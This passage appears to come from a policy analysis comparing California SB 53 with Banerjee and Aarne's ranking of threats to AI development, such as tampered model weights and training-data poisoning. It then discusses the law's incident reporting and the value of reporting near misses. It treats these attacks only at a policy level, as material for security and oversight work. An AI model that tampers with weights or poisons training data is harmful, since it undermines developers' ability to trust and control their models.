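The law also has a different emphasis from Banerjee and Aarne's ranking. The law names changes to weights, which they rank low, but Mayer Brown's list of required topics has no separate entry for training data or training code. A developer might still have to address poisoning under the broader requirements on catastrophic risk.

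*California SB 53* also sets up a channel for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, these include unauthorised changes to a frontier model's weights that result in harm. Under that definition, a developer that caught an altered checkpoint before using it would not have to report it. Yet such near misses are the evidence developers most need to estimate how often people attempt these attacks. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI companies and US security agencies would share information about threats, which could also collect reports of near misses.
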